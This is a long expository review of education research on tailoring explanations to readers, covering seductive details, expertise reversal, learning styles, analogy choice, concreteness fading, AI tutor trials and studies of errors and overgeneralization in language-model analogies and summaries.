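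According to Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning*, Sundararajan and Adesope found more harm when an irrelevant detail sat next to an informative diagram or stayed on the screen throughout, and more on paper than in digital formats. ACU's *Seductive details* adds that the harm was larger when students couldn't control the pace. Someone reading an assistant's answer usually can control it, so 0.16 is a better guess for her than 0.41, and the effect of a single stray sentence may be smaller still. In an email quoted in Learning and the Brain's *Seductive details*, Sundararajan advised teachers that the effect "is fairly small" and not worth much guilt.

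### Lessons where the details did no harm

Tislar and Steelman tried to fix the problems they had found in earlier work. They wrote three versions of a lesson on plate tectonics, one plain, one with dull irrelevant details, and one with interesting irrelevant details. The two sets of details had nearly the same number of words and the same reading level. A separate group had rated every sentence for interest and importance beforehand. The 132 undergraduates had no time limit, and half got a list of learning objectives.

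Without the objectives, the interesting details did no detectable harm. With them, students who read the interesting details scored 8.78 out of 10 on the content of the lesson, compared with 9.44 for the plain version and 9.60 for the dull details. Tislar and Steelman expected the opposite, since objectives should help readers see what to ignore. They have no good explanation for the result. The groups had only about 20 students each, and most students scored near the maximum, which leaves little room for differences. The interesting details also weren't much more interesting than the lesson, with raters giving them 5.37 for interest and the lesson 4.69. Even so, the experiment is one of the fairer tests in this literature, and it didn't find consistent harm.

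Prior knowledge seems to protect people from the harm done by irrelevant detail. Zambrano, Centeno Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Los detalles seductores en el aprendizaje en línea de matemáticas*, taught vectors to 163 Ecuadorian pupils by video call. Among beginners, those whose slides had irrelevant animated pictures scored 3.15 out of 5, and those with useful diagrams scored 4.27. Among pupils who had already studied vectors, the scores were 4.25 and 4.22. However, these advanced pupils had averaged 4.38 on a similar test before the lesson, so there was almost no learning for the pictures to disrupt. Better evidence comes from other researchers, who have found the same pattern. *Punchline with(out) purpose*, which reviews this work alongside research on humour in teaching, notes that the harm has appeared specifically among learners with less prior knowledge or lower achievement.

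Some details help. *Testing the seductive details effect* (Wang, Ardasheva and colleagues, 2021) found that students who read long seductive passages did better on transfer than students who read short ones or none, though adding more pictures gave no such benefit. This may be because, as Tislar and Steelman mention, a supposedly irrelevant detail sometimes gives readers context or reinforces a main idea without the experimenter noticing.

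Irrelevant details may also help learners persist. Wesenberg and colleagues found that their digressions about coral made students more interested, and that this interest partly improved learning, even though the digressions did harm in other ways. They also cite earlier studies in which such details made learners more satisfied and less unhappy with a unit. They list one of these, by Sitzmann and Johnson, both among studies where better feelings helped learning and among studies where learners spent less time on the relevant material.

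This matters more for online courses than for laboratories. Participants in an experiment will usually finish a dull page because they are getting money or course credit, while someone taking an online course can close the tab. Most of the studies in the 2020 analysis used lessons of six to twelve minutes, too short for boredom to matter much, so they can't show whether a few digressions would keep people in a course for weeks. If digressions did, a loss of 0.16 standard deviations would be worth accepting. Adesope's group was studying whether the emotional benefits make up for the harm, and the question still looks open.

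### Irrelevant neuroscience and satisfied readers

Seductive details can also change how good an explanation seems. For example, psychologists might find that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble setting aside their own point of view. A bad, circular one is that they are poor at judging what others know. Either explanation could also mention that brain scans show activity in the frontal lobes. The scans don't explain anything, because any mental process involves some brain activity.

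Weisberg and colleagues (2008) wrote good and bad explanations, each with and without irrelevant neuroscience, and asked people how satisfying they were, as *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes. Explanations with neuroscience got higher ratings. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, in a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, the boost was especially clear for bad explanations, while experts thought the neuroscience made the good ones worse. People comparing two explanations could usually pick the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

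The effect has limits. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate a related finding, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that readers judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed and poor when it didn't. Other features besides neuroscience also raise ratings for no good reason. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer explanations that are longer, or that attach an empty label to the thing they are supposed to explain.

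Readers' ratings are therefore weak evidence that a tailored explanation is good. If basketball fans prefer the version that mentions basketball, they may have understood Newton's third law better, or they may just like basketball. A developer who chose explanations by ratings alone could end up with a model that adds pleasing but irrelevant details to everything, especially to weak explanations, because those details raise their ratings most. Finding out whether readers have understood requires testing them on the content.

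### Telling an example from a distraction

Harp and Mayer counted material as irrelevant if it "is not related to a step in the cause-and-effect explanation", even if it was related to the general topic. That definition suggests a test for passages about the reader's hobby in an assistant's answer. The test is to identify the core claim, or link between claims, that each passage illustrates, and then check whether the passage would have to change if that claim or link were false. If so, it is an example; otherwise, it is a seductive detail.

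In the rebound explanation, the fan's shoes push down on the floor and the floor pushes up on them just as hard. This passes the test because it would be wrong if paired forces weren't equal. The assistant might add that Michael Jordan won the 1988 dunk contest by taking off from near the free-throw line. That detail is about jumping, and the fan will enjoy it, but it would still be true if the floor pushed back half as hard or a second late. It is as irrelevant to the third law as the swimmers are to how lightning forms.

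A single passage can contain both irrelevant details and details the example needs. If the rebound comes with two seconds left, a one-point lead and a roaring crowd, the assistant can cut those three details and the example still works, but it has to keep the floor.

An example can pass the test and still be inaccurate. The dribble in which the floor "then reacts" is about the third law but gets it wrong. A passage that fails the test may still be worth keeping if a bored reader needs a break, and the evidence suggests putting it at the end, clearly marked as an aside. The worst place is probably the opening, where an assistant may bring up basketball to show that it remembers her. A quick "since you play basketball" is unlikely to do harm, but a paragraph about dunk contests before the physics starts could lead her to focus on the basketball instead of the physics.

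In all these experiments, everyone in a group got the same details, so it is unclear how far the results apply to details chosen to match the reader. A matched detail might be better at keeping a fan interested and reading. But if irrelevant details do harm by activating the wrong prior knowledge, a matched one could also do more harm, because the fan knows far more about Michael Jordan than the art student does. She also has some reason to think that a fact the assistant picked for her must matter, and in the lightning experiment, details did harm when students believed they mattered.

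## Experiments that match level, tone and presentation format

The basketball fan and the art student may also differ in how much physics they already know, and an assistant can adjust how much help it gives accordingly. It can change the tone too, or the format, for instance by using diagrams instead of text. There is fairly good evidence that the right amount of help depends on what the reader knows. The evidence is much weaker for the popular idea that each person learns best in a particular format.

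### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the subject. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. In one physics problem, an 80 kg skater pushes a 60 kg skater with a force of 240 newtons. Ignoring friction, how does each of them accelerate?

An experimenter might give half the students only the problem, and the other half the problem with a full solution:

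1. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the lighter skater accelerates at 240 ÷ 60 = 4 metres per second squared.
2. While he pushes her, she pushes back on him just as hard. There is therefore a force of 240 newtons on him too, in the opposite direction.
3. He accelerates backwards at 240 ÷ 80 = 3 metres per second squared.

A beginner who gets only the problem will probably search for a formula, and may decide that the heavier skater stays put because he did the pushing. In cognitive load theory, that search is extraneous load. The worked solution spares her the search and shows her step 2, which is the point of the exercise. A student who has solved a dozen such problems already knows step 2. If she gets the solution, she has to read it and reconcile it with her own method, and she misses the practice of solving the problem herself.

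The effect also occurs with written explanations. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment by Oksa and colleagues (2010), who gave people extracts from Shakespeare either alone or with a line-by-line modern translation and explanatory notes. Novices learned more with this help, but Shakespeare experts learned more without it. An assistant makes a similar choice when it decides how much to explain.

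Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled the research in 2025. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports their two main estimates:

- People with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with a little (d = 0.505).
- People with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with a little support than with a lot (d = 0.428 in favour of less support).

So the average novice with plenty of support would score higher than about 69% of novices with little, while the average expert with little support would score higher than about 67% of experts with plenty. According to The eLearning Coach, the analysis covered 176 effects from 60 experiments with 5,924 participants.

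The effect was strongest in higher education, and there are few studies of primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities, so the Shakespeare result may not be typical. Prior knowledge comes in degrees, so who counts as an "expert" depends on where each study sets the cutoff. Experimenters can usually assign the amount of support at random, but not prior knowledge. The experts in a study may therefore also be older or keener than the novices, which could account for part of the difference between them.

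Suppose an assistant can't tell whether its reader is a beginner. If we take the two averages at face value, a beginner does about 0.51 standard deviations worse with too little help, and an expert does about 0.43 worse with too much. The expected losses are equal when there is a 46% chance that the reader is a beginner, because 0.505 × 0.46 and 0.428 × 0.54 both come to about 0.23. Above that, it is better to include the help. In written answers, I would include it even at a lower chance, since an expert can skip a worked solution.

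An assistant can often find out what a reader knows more reliably by asking a question than by guessing. Learning and the Brain advises teachers to open a unit with questions that reveal what students already know. An assistant could ask which skater pushes harder, and someone who answers "the heavier one" needs step 2, even if her profile mentions a physics degree.

The assistant can also give an expert less support without giving her fewer claims. It can leave out the arithmetic and still state that the two forces are equal and act on different bodies. If it omits one of those claims because it assumes she knows it, the explanation is complete only if that assumption is right.

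### Software that adapts to the learner's level

School trials suggest that adapting to level also matters outside the laboratory. *The effectiveness of technology-supported personalised learning in low- and middle-income countries* (Major, Francis and Tsapali, 2021) pooled 15 randomized trials with 53,029 learners aged 6 to 15. On average, pupils who used personalised learning software scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in mathematics or literacy than pupils who didn't.

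The size of the gain depended on what the software did:

| Type of personalization | Trials | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted content or pace to the learner's level | 6 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.42 |
| Only matched interests or gave personalized feedback and support | 9 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

One of the six adaptive programs, which Banerjee and colleagues tested in India, set mathematics tasks at each child's current level. Its effect was 0.39. Children who are years behind the syllabus can't follow a lesson taught at the official level, whatever the topic.

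The contrast between 0.35 and 0.13 is less secure than it looks in the table. Nobody randomly assigned trials to use adaptive software, and the two rows differ in other ways too. Eight of the nine trials in the lower row took place in China and used software from a single research programme at Stanford University, compared with only one of the six in the upper row. The contrast therefore mostly compares that programme's trials with other trials.

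The upper row also includes a trial of 320 children in Malawi with an oddly small reported standard error of 0.03, when a trial that size would normally have one of about 0.11. This gives it a great deal of weight, but the other five trials, weighted by their reported precision, still average about 0.30.

Some of the overall gain of 0.18 may come from extra time spent on mathematics, whether or not the teaching was personalized. The software sessions typically came on top of ordinary lessons, and most control groups got nothing in their place. The extra time doesn't obviously explain the gap between the rows, because pupils in both kinds of trial got it.

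Major and colleagues looked only at low- and middle-income countries, and warn that their results may not carry over even to other countries in that group. Wang, Tigelaar and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of moderators of the effects of technology-enhanced adaptive learning*, examine what makes adaptive technology more or less effective for primary and secondary pupils. A moderator is a feature, such as the subject or the pupils' age, that is associated with larger or smaller effects. Any such analysis is difficult because studies that share one feature often share several, as the Chinese trials do.

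### Learning styles and the crossover test

Many people believe that they are "visual" or "verbal" learners and learn more when a lesson comes in their preferred format. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, call this the meshing hypothesis. A large industry promotes it. An earlier review they cite counted 71 schemes for sorting learners, and in 2008 one vendor charged about $5 per student for a classification.

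Pashler and colleagues set out what an experiment would have to do to support the idea. It must sort learners by style, randomly assign the learners within each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. Then the method that works best for one group must differ from the method that works best for another. Statisticians call this a crossover interaction. These invented scores show what does and doesn't count:

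| | Taught with diagrams | Taught with text |
|---|---|---|
| **Crossover** | | |
| "Visual" learners | 80 | 70 |
| "Verbal" learners | 65 | 75 |
| **No crossover** | | |
| "Visual" learners | 80 | 60 |
| "Verbal" learners | 75 | 70 |

In the lower half, diagrams help the visual learners by 20 points and the verbal learners by only 5. Both groups do better with diagrams, so everyone should get them and there is no reason to sort the learners.

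Pashler and colleagues found only one study that might have met their standard, and its evidence was weak. In that study, Sternberg and colleagues tested 324 gifted students but used only about a third of them in the relevant comparison. They excluded outliers without saying why, and the result appeared only in heavily processed scores. Several sounder experiments found no benefit from matching. Massa and Mayer, for example, wrote an electronics lesson with two sets of help screens, one with extra text and one with diagrams. They sorted students using nearly 20 measures of preference and ability, and students did no better with the help that matched their preference.

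According to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), Hattie and O'Leary drew on 17 meta-analyses and found an effect of d = 0.04 in studies that tested matching teaching to students' learning styles. The University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?* puts the number of students at over 100,000. In studies that only correlate styles with achievement, the average correlation is 0.24. Hattie and O'Leary argue that these correlational studies often confuse styles with strategies. Summarising each page while reading, for example, is a strategy, and it may well help people who have never thought of themselves as verbal learners.

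One pooled estimate is well above zero, with an average benefit from matching of about 0.32 standard deviations across 21 experiments that compared matched with unmatched formats. But the average can be positive even when one format is better for everyone. In the lower half of the table, matching raises visual learners' scores by 20 points and lowers verbal learners' scores by 5, so the average effect is positive even though diagrams are better for both groups. In the 21 experiments, only 11 of 42 outcome measures showed the crossover that the hypothesis needs, with each group doing better in its matched format. Most of the experiments also fell short of a standard set of quality criteria, and the individual effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

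Expectations may produce some of the positive results. In 2015, Moser and Zumbach gave students a learning-styles test and then told them a false result. The students did better with material that matched the style they had been told they had, but not with material that matched their real result. An assistant that says "since you're a visual learner, here's a diagram" might help the reader slightly in the same way, but it could also persuade her that she can't learn from text.

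### Preferences and what helps

In Massa and Mayer's experiment, students who said they preferred pictures tended to choose pictures when they wanted a technical term explained. But this preference had hardly any relation to their measured abilities, and following it didn't improve their performance.

This matters for assistants because users tend to tell them their preferences. A user's preference for diagrams is a good reason to offer one, but it is weak evidence that she will understand a diagram better. A note that she has never studied forces is more useful, and the assistant should probably give it more weight.

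The subject is often a better guide to format than the reader is. For example, the claim that paired forces act on different bodies suits a drawing of two skaters with one arrow on each. The drawing shows both the art student and the basketball fan why the forces don't cancel. A reader who asks for text only should get text, but the writer then has to state which force acts on which skater.

### "Your lungs" instead of "the lungs"

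Tone is the easiest thing to change. In *A Personalization Effect in Multimedia Learning*, Mayer, Fennell and colleagues (2004) played students a short narrated animation about how breathing works. One version had a formal script. The other only changed "the" to "your" in 12 places, so that "the lungs" became "your lungs". In three experiments, students who heard "your" did better on transfer questions, which asked them to apply the explanation to new problems, but they didn't do reliably better at recalling it.

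Mayer and colleagues think that the conversational wording made students process the material more actively. The experiments isolate the effect of presentation well, because both scripts made the same claims about breathing and differed by a single word. However, everyone in the conversational group heard the same script, so the experiments support addressing the reader directly but didn't test whether different readers need different tones.

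Even "your" can change the content when an explanation includes numbers. "An adult's lungs take in about half a litre of air in a normal breath" is roughly true, but "Your lungs take in about half a litre" is false if the reader is six. The pronoun turns a general claim into one about the reader, so the assistant needs to know that it is true of her.

### The AI tutors of 2026

Two 2026 trials of AI tutors had quite different results, but neither isolates tailoring, because each tested access to a tutor as a whole. In Sierra Leone, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations in mathematics after eight weeks among 1,763 pupils, with stronger pupils gaining more. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, though the confidence interval for the gain runs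 from 0.027 to 0.488 standard deviations. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. It reports a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, much like the gain from Khan Academy practice without AI. The Sierra Leone pupils also had class discussion, pair work and lessons that teachers had planned around the tutor. Two pupils shared each device, so the tutor was often not answering one identifiable reader. The Tennessee pupils seldom used Khanmigo. As with Learn Your Way, there was no comparison group with the same tutor and lessons but no tailoring.

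## Experiments on the choice of analogy or example

An assistant that knows a reader's hobby can draw analogies from it as well as examples. Jumping for a rebound is an example of Newton's third law, because the law applies to the player's shoes and the floor. Water in a pipe is only an analogy for electric current, because the two behave alike only in some ways. In the algebra experiments, researchers could replace a house with a football ticket and keep the same equation. A writer who explains electricity through water can't keep all of its behavior the same, so her choice of analogy can affect what readers believe about electricity.

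### Structure mapping

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out rules for how people interpret an analogy. The reader pairs objects in a familiar domain, the base, with objects in a new one, the target, and assumes that relations between objects in the base also hold between their partners in the target. If an atom is like the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The sun attracts the planets, so the reader infers that the nucleus attracts the electrons. She doesn't infer that the nucleus is yellow, because colour is a feature of one object and not a relation between two.

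Readers don't carry over every relation in an analogy. The sun is more massive and hotter than its planets, but when people compare an atom to the solar system, they usually carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, attribute this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass affects how strongly two bodies attract each other and which one orbits the other, while temperature affects neither.

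This preference makes analogies useful, but it doesn't separate true relations from false ones. When an atom is compared to the solar system, orbits are as much a part of the system as attraction is, yet electrons don't circle the nucleus along neat paths as planets circle the sun. A beginner who is reading to learn about atoms can't check each relation against what she already knows, as a physicist could.

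The usual comparison between water and electricity has the same problem. The first six rows of this table show correspondences that Gentner and Gentner describe, and the last two show where the comparison fails.

| Water system | Electric circuit | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump or raised tank | Battery | Yes |
| Pressure difference | Voltage | Yes |
| Amount of water passing each second | Current | Yes |
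| Narrow pipe | Resistor | Yes |
| More pressure, more flow | More voltage, more current | Yes |
| Narrower pipe, less flow | More resistance, less current | Yes |
| Water spills out of a cut pipe | Current stops in a cut wire | No |
| Opening a tap starts the flow | Opening a switch stops the current | No |

An assistant could mention only the first six rows and write nothing false. The reader might still infer the other two for herself.

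### Flowing water and moving crowds

Gentner and Gentner wanted to know whether people reason with analogies for electricity or only borrow words like "flow" from them. They compared two common analogies, one that treats current as flowing water and another that treats it as a crowd moving through corridors, with resistors as narrow gates.

To tell the two apart, they needed problems on which the pictures might lead to different answers. Suppose a 6-volt battery drives a current through a 3-ohm resistor. Current equals voltage divided by resistance, so it is 2 amperes. Adding a second, identical part has these effects:

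- A second battery in line with the first doubles the voltage, and the current rises to 4 amperes.
- A second battery alongside the first leaves the voltage unchanged, and the current stays at 2 amperes.
- A second resistor in line with the first doubles the resistance, and the current falls to 1 ampere.
- A second resistor alongside the first gives the current another path, and the total rises to 4 amperes.

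Picturing electricity as flowing water should help people reason about batteries. Stacking one tank on another doubles the height of the water and therefore the pressure, while tanks side by side give the same pressure as one. Picturing a moving crowd should help with resistors, since two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one. Two narrow pipes side by side also let through more water than one, but people who picture water tend to count two obstacles and conclude that less gets through. One interviewee made this mistake, then quickly reached the right answer when the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd.

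In the first experiment, 36 students who knew little physics solved the problems and then reported which picture they had used. Gentner and Gentner analysed only the 15 who had used the same picture throughout, leaving out anyone who used water without understanding how tanks behave. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the reverse. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value is below 0.05 but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.053. The students also brought their own pictures rather than being assigned one, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

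The second experiment taught 18 people one analogy each for electric current. Seven learned about a crowd of mice, six about water driven by a pump and five about water from a tank. All 18 also learned the formula for current and had to solve at least four of five simple problems with it. In 93% of its answers about two resistors in parallel, the mouse group said the current would be at least as high as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. The mouse group also scored higher on a stricter measure, which counted only answers that the current would rise, but that difference was not significant.

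Contrary to the prediction, people who had learned about tanks did no better on batteries than the others, apparently because they didn't understand tanks. They got only 35% of the questions about the water system itself right. Gentner and Gentner conclude that an analogy helps only if the person already knows the relevant relations in the system it draws on. The same applies to analogies from hobbies, since a basketball fan who has never wondered why a ball bounces has no understanding of bouncing to apply to physics.

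These experiments are too small to measure how often analogies lead people to different conclusions, but they show how it can happen. Suppose an assistant explains electric current to the art student as flowing water and to the basketball fan as a crowd squeezing through the gates of an arena. Both explanations include the correct formula, and both readers can use it to calculate the current through one resistor. But when the assistant asks what happens if they add a second resistor in parallel, the fan expects more current and the art student expects less.

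The art student's version distorted the content because it encouraged a wrong inference, even though it contained no false sentences. Both readers would pass a quiz on the formula, and only a question about a case the explanations didn't cover would reveal the difference.

### One analogy or several

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) found in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* that medical students often kept wrong inferences from analogies despite later lessons. In open-ended interviews, students tended to reduce a complicated subject to the part that a simple analogy covered.

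One such analogy compares blood vessels to household plumbing. When fluid moves steadily through rigid pipes, the main obstacle is narrowness. In the body there are two more obstacles, because vessel walls stretch and the heart has to accelerate the blood with every beat. The students knew that blood vessels are flexible, but they often treated stretching as just another way for a vessel to widen or narrow, even though they had usually been taught the full account.

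Students also compared a failing heart to a balloon that has gone slack from overstretching. Failing hearts do get bigger, but according to Spiro and colleagues, the enlargement is a response to the failure, which is caused by how the heart muscle is activated. The word "compliance" misled some students too. It is the technical term for how easily a vessel stretches, but they took it to mean that the vessel gives way under pressure or obeys orders from the nervous system.

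Spiro and colleagues don't report how many students made these mistakes, and they had no comparison group that learned without the analogies. The subject is hard, so some students might have made the same mistakes anyway.

Warning students about the limits of an analogy isn't enough, Spiro and colleagues argue, because students remember the analogy and forget the warning. They recommend adding more analogies, each of which corrects an earlier one. For the way a muscle fibre contracts, they use this sequence:

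1. A rowing crew has many small arms that pull back and forth, like the tiny arms inside a muscle fibre. But rowers pull in unison, and the arms in a muscle don't.
2. Two crews facing each other in one boat pull towards the middle, as a muscle does. But oars slip through the water, while the arms in a muscle attach to a neighbouring strand.
3. A turnbuckle, a threaded fitting that draws two rods together, pulls attached parts towards the middle. But it has nothing like the small arms.
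4. Chinese finger cuffs, woven tubes that tighten when you pull on them, get thinner as they stretch and can stretch only so far. The same is true of the muscle fibre.
5. On a galley, someone can call out which rowers should row. This corrects the idea that all the arms in a muscle pull at once.

Students then combine the analogies into one mental image and focus on the part that fits the question. Five images are a lot for a beginner to keep track of, and Spiro and colleagues hadn't completed a formal test of this method. They recommend it for advanced students of complex subjects and accept simpler explanations elsewhere.

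Tailoring can make a reader less likely to get several analogies. An assistant that remembers a user's love of rowing has a reason to use only the rowing crew analogy. If it gives a mechanic only the turnbuckle analogy, the result is fragmentation, because the two readers get different parts of the account.

### Concrete and abstract examples

Familiar details may also make it harder for people to apply what they learn outside the setting in which they learned it. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler argued this in a much-discussed 2008 paper in *Science*. They taught undergraduates a mathematical system with three elements and a rule for combining any two. It works like a clock whose only hours are 0, 1 and 2, so two hours after 2 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

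Some students learned the system with arbitrary symbols. Others learned it by working out how much liquid was left over when they combined measuring cups that were one third full, two thirds full or full. Both groups learned the rules about equally well. They then worked out a children's game that followed the same rules. The students who had learned with symbols averaged 76% on the game, compared with 44% for those who had used cups.

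Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) reports that two or three concrete examples were no better than one. Students who got a concrete example and then symbols did worse than those who got only symbols.

Jones (2009), in *Transfer, Abstraction, and Context*, objected that the cups and the symbols differed mathematically as well as in how concrete they were. The cups represent amounts that add up, but the symbols and the objects in the children's game don't, so the game was more like the symbols to begin with. Jones also pointed out that the experimenters told students to use what they had just learned on a very similar task, which is an easy kind of transfer.

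De Bock, Deprez and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?* (2011) and added a concrete final task about slices of pizza. Students who learned with the symbols did better on the children's game, but those who learned with the cups did better on the pizza task.

The cups may also have been a poor example. Trninic, Kapur and Sinha (2019), in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, noticed that the full cup had represented zero, so students had to accept that combining two full cups leaves one full cup. They used an empty cup instead and described the cups, the symbols and the later tasks with objects as children's games. The table gives the average percentage scores in the three experiments.

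| Experiment | Learned with | Test on the lesson | Children's game | Concrete task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and co-workers | Symbols | 80 | 76 | not tested |
| | Cups | 76 | 44 | not tested |
| De Bock and colleagues | Symbols | 64 to 71 | 75 | 73 |
| | Cups | 76 to 77 | 50 | 84 |
| Trninic and colleagues | Symbols | 70 | 78 | 90 |
| | Cups, with an empty one as zero | 95 | 73 | 95 |

With the redesigned cups, the difference on the children's game was small enough to be due to chance. Structure mapping explains this well. Everyone knows that adding nothing changes nothing, and the empty cup lets students apply that relation where the system requires it. With the full cup, their everyday knowledge conflicted with the rule. But Trninic and colleagues changed the cover stories at the same time, so they can't tell how much each change contributed.

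A teacher can also start with a concrete example and gradually remove its details, a method called concreteness fading. McNeil and Fyfe (2012) tested this method in *"Concreteness fading" promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*. They taught one group the system with cups, then with the Roman numerals I, II and III, and then with arbitrary symbols, and explained how each step was linked to the last. A second group learned only with symbols, and a third with three concrete examples. The researchers tested all three groups immediately, a week later and three weeks later.

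Across the three tests, the fading group averaged 22.9 out of 24, compared with 20.0 for the other two groups combined (d = 0.83). The group with only concrete examples did badly on the first test, so this comparison makes fading look better than a comparison with symbols alone would. The symbols group averaged about 21 on each test, and McNeil and Fyfe report no separate test of fading against it. Goldstone and Son (2005) provide some support from a different subject. In *The transfer of scientific principles using concrete and idealized simulations*, they found the best transfer when a simulation's realistic elements became simplified shapes partway through.

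An assistant could use fading in a tailored explanation by starting with an example familiar to the reader and ending with the same account for everyone. It could start with the rebound for the fan, then show her a drawing of two circles with an arrow on each, and finish with "A pushes on B exactly as hard as B pushes on A." For the art student, it could start with the charcoal and finish with the same drawing and sentence.

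### Analogies written by a language model

Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, tested analogies from GPT-4o at a Chinese high school. They asked the model for three analogies for each of ten concepts in physics and biology. Only 16 of the 30 were free of error. The errors included objects behaving in ways real objects don't, comparisons that didn't fit the concept, and objects that changed roles partway through.

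With four rules against these errors added to the prompt, the model wrote another 30 analogies, of which 16 were again correct. When the model chose the best of three for each concept, 6 of the 10 chosen analogies were correct. All five of the chosen biology analogies were sound, but three of the five in physics were wrong.

For the classroom test, Shao and colleagues used two biology concepts (blood sugar regulation and the immune response) and two physics concepts (nuclear fission and fusion, and wave-particle duality). They deliberately included one of the incorrect analogies, the one for fission and fusion. Students aged 15 to 17 answered 20 multiple-choice questions on these concepts, which they hadn't yet studied. Half read textbook explanations, and the other half read the same explanations with an analogy before each. The researchers dropped five test papers with many blank answers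 and analysed 44, 22 from each group.

The students given analogies did better in biology (p = 0.042) but not in physics. The physics analogies were worse, and the textbook explanations also differed, so this doesn't mean that analogies suit biology better. Students said the physics explanations were short enough to follow without help, while the long biology ones were easier to get through with an overview. A plain summary might therefore have helped just as much.

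One of the sound biology analogies caused a problem by leaving out part of the immune response. According to the textbook, antigen-presenting cells such as B cells recognise antigens, the molecules that mark an invader, and plasma cells release antibodies to eliminate them. The analogy covered only the plasma cells. On one question, the share of correct answers was 27 percentage points lower among students who had the analogy, a difference of about six students out of 22. Some of them chose an answer in which plasma cells recognise the antigens.

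A single question with 22 students in each group is weak evidence, but the wrong answers are consistent with the omission. The correct account was also on the page, but two of the students interviewed said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear.

The analogies also made students more confident in both subjects, though accuracy on wave-particle duality didn't change significantly. Within each group and concept, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. Students who misunderstood would therefore have had little reason to review the explanation, and an assistant that asked "Does that make sense?" would have learned little from a yes. Shao and colleagues conclude that such analogies aren't yet suitable for students working without a teacher.

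Models newer than GPT-4o may make fewer factual errors, but they won't necessarily fix the omissions, because every analogy leaves something out and the writer has to decide what to say about it. The experiment also didn't test matching analogies to individual readers, since everyone in the analogy group got the same ones.

### What a tailored analogy has to state

The physics teacher whom Shao and colleagues interviewed sensibly advised applying an analogy to only part of a concept. Falling dominoes work well for the chain reaction in nuclear fission, but nothing in everyday life corresponds to the conversion of mass into energy, so any analogy a model produces for it will probably be wrong.

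When using an analogy, an assistant should state which things correspond, which tempting inference is false, and where the comparison stops holding. If Spiro and colleagues are right about warnings, a general disclaimer that no analogy is perfect will do little. The assistant would do better to state the correct claim where the analogy would mislead.

Suppose the assistant tells the basketball fan that forces are like the results of games, because every win for one team is a loss for another. This comparison captures the fact that forces come in pairs, at the same time and on different bodies. But the stronger team usually wins, so the fan may infer that the heavier body pushes harder. A safer version would be:

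"In every basketball game, one team wins and the other loses at the same moment. Forces also come in pairs, with one force on each body, but neither body wins because the two forces are always equally strong and point in opposite directions, even when a truck hits a car. How much each body speeds up or slows down also depends on its mass, which the comparison with basketball doesn't cover."

More than half of that passage corrects or limits the analogy. The assistant would do better here to use the rebound, which is a real instance of the law and needs less correction.

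## Comparisons of original texts with versions rewritten for other readers

Researchers also study tailoring by having a model rewrite or summarize a source text, sometimes for a particular kind of reader, and then coding what the model added, dropped or changed. This can catch errors that experiments with learners miss, such as a missing claim that no quiz asked about, but it can't show whether a reader would have been misled.

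### How a finding loses its limits

Suppose a report on a clinical trial includes the sentence, "Over six weeks, the drug reduced headaches in this sample of 40 adults." A model shortening it for a general reader could reach "The drug works" in three steps:

1. "The drug reduced headaches in adults." The six weeks and the size of the sample are gone.
2. "The drug reduces headaches." The adults are gone too, and the present tense has turned one result into a general rule.
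3. "The drug works." Now it isn't even clear what the drug does.

A mother who reads only the last version might give the drug to her ten-year-old or take it daily for a year, though the trial doesn't support either use. Each step looks like ordinary editing, and the drug did work in the trial, but the rewrite has distorted the content by making a core claim stronger.

### Overgeneralized summaries of research

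Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for changes like these in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They coded a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantifier ("statins reduce heart attacks"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The first kind of claim, called a generic, leaves it unclear whether the writer means some, most or all cases.

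Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a broad conclusion. For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this explanation, and they tried only one wording of the request.

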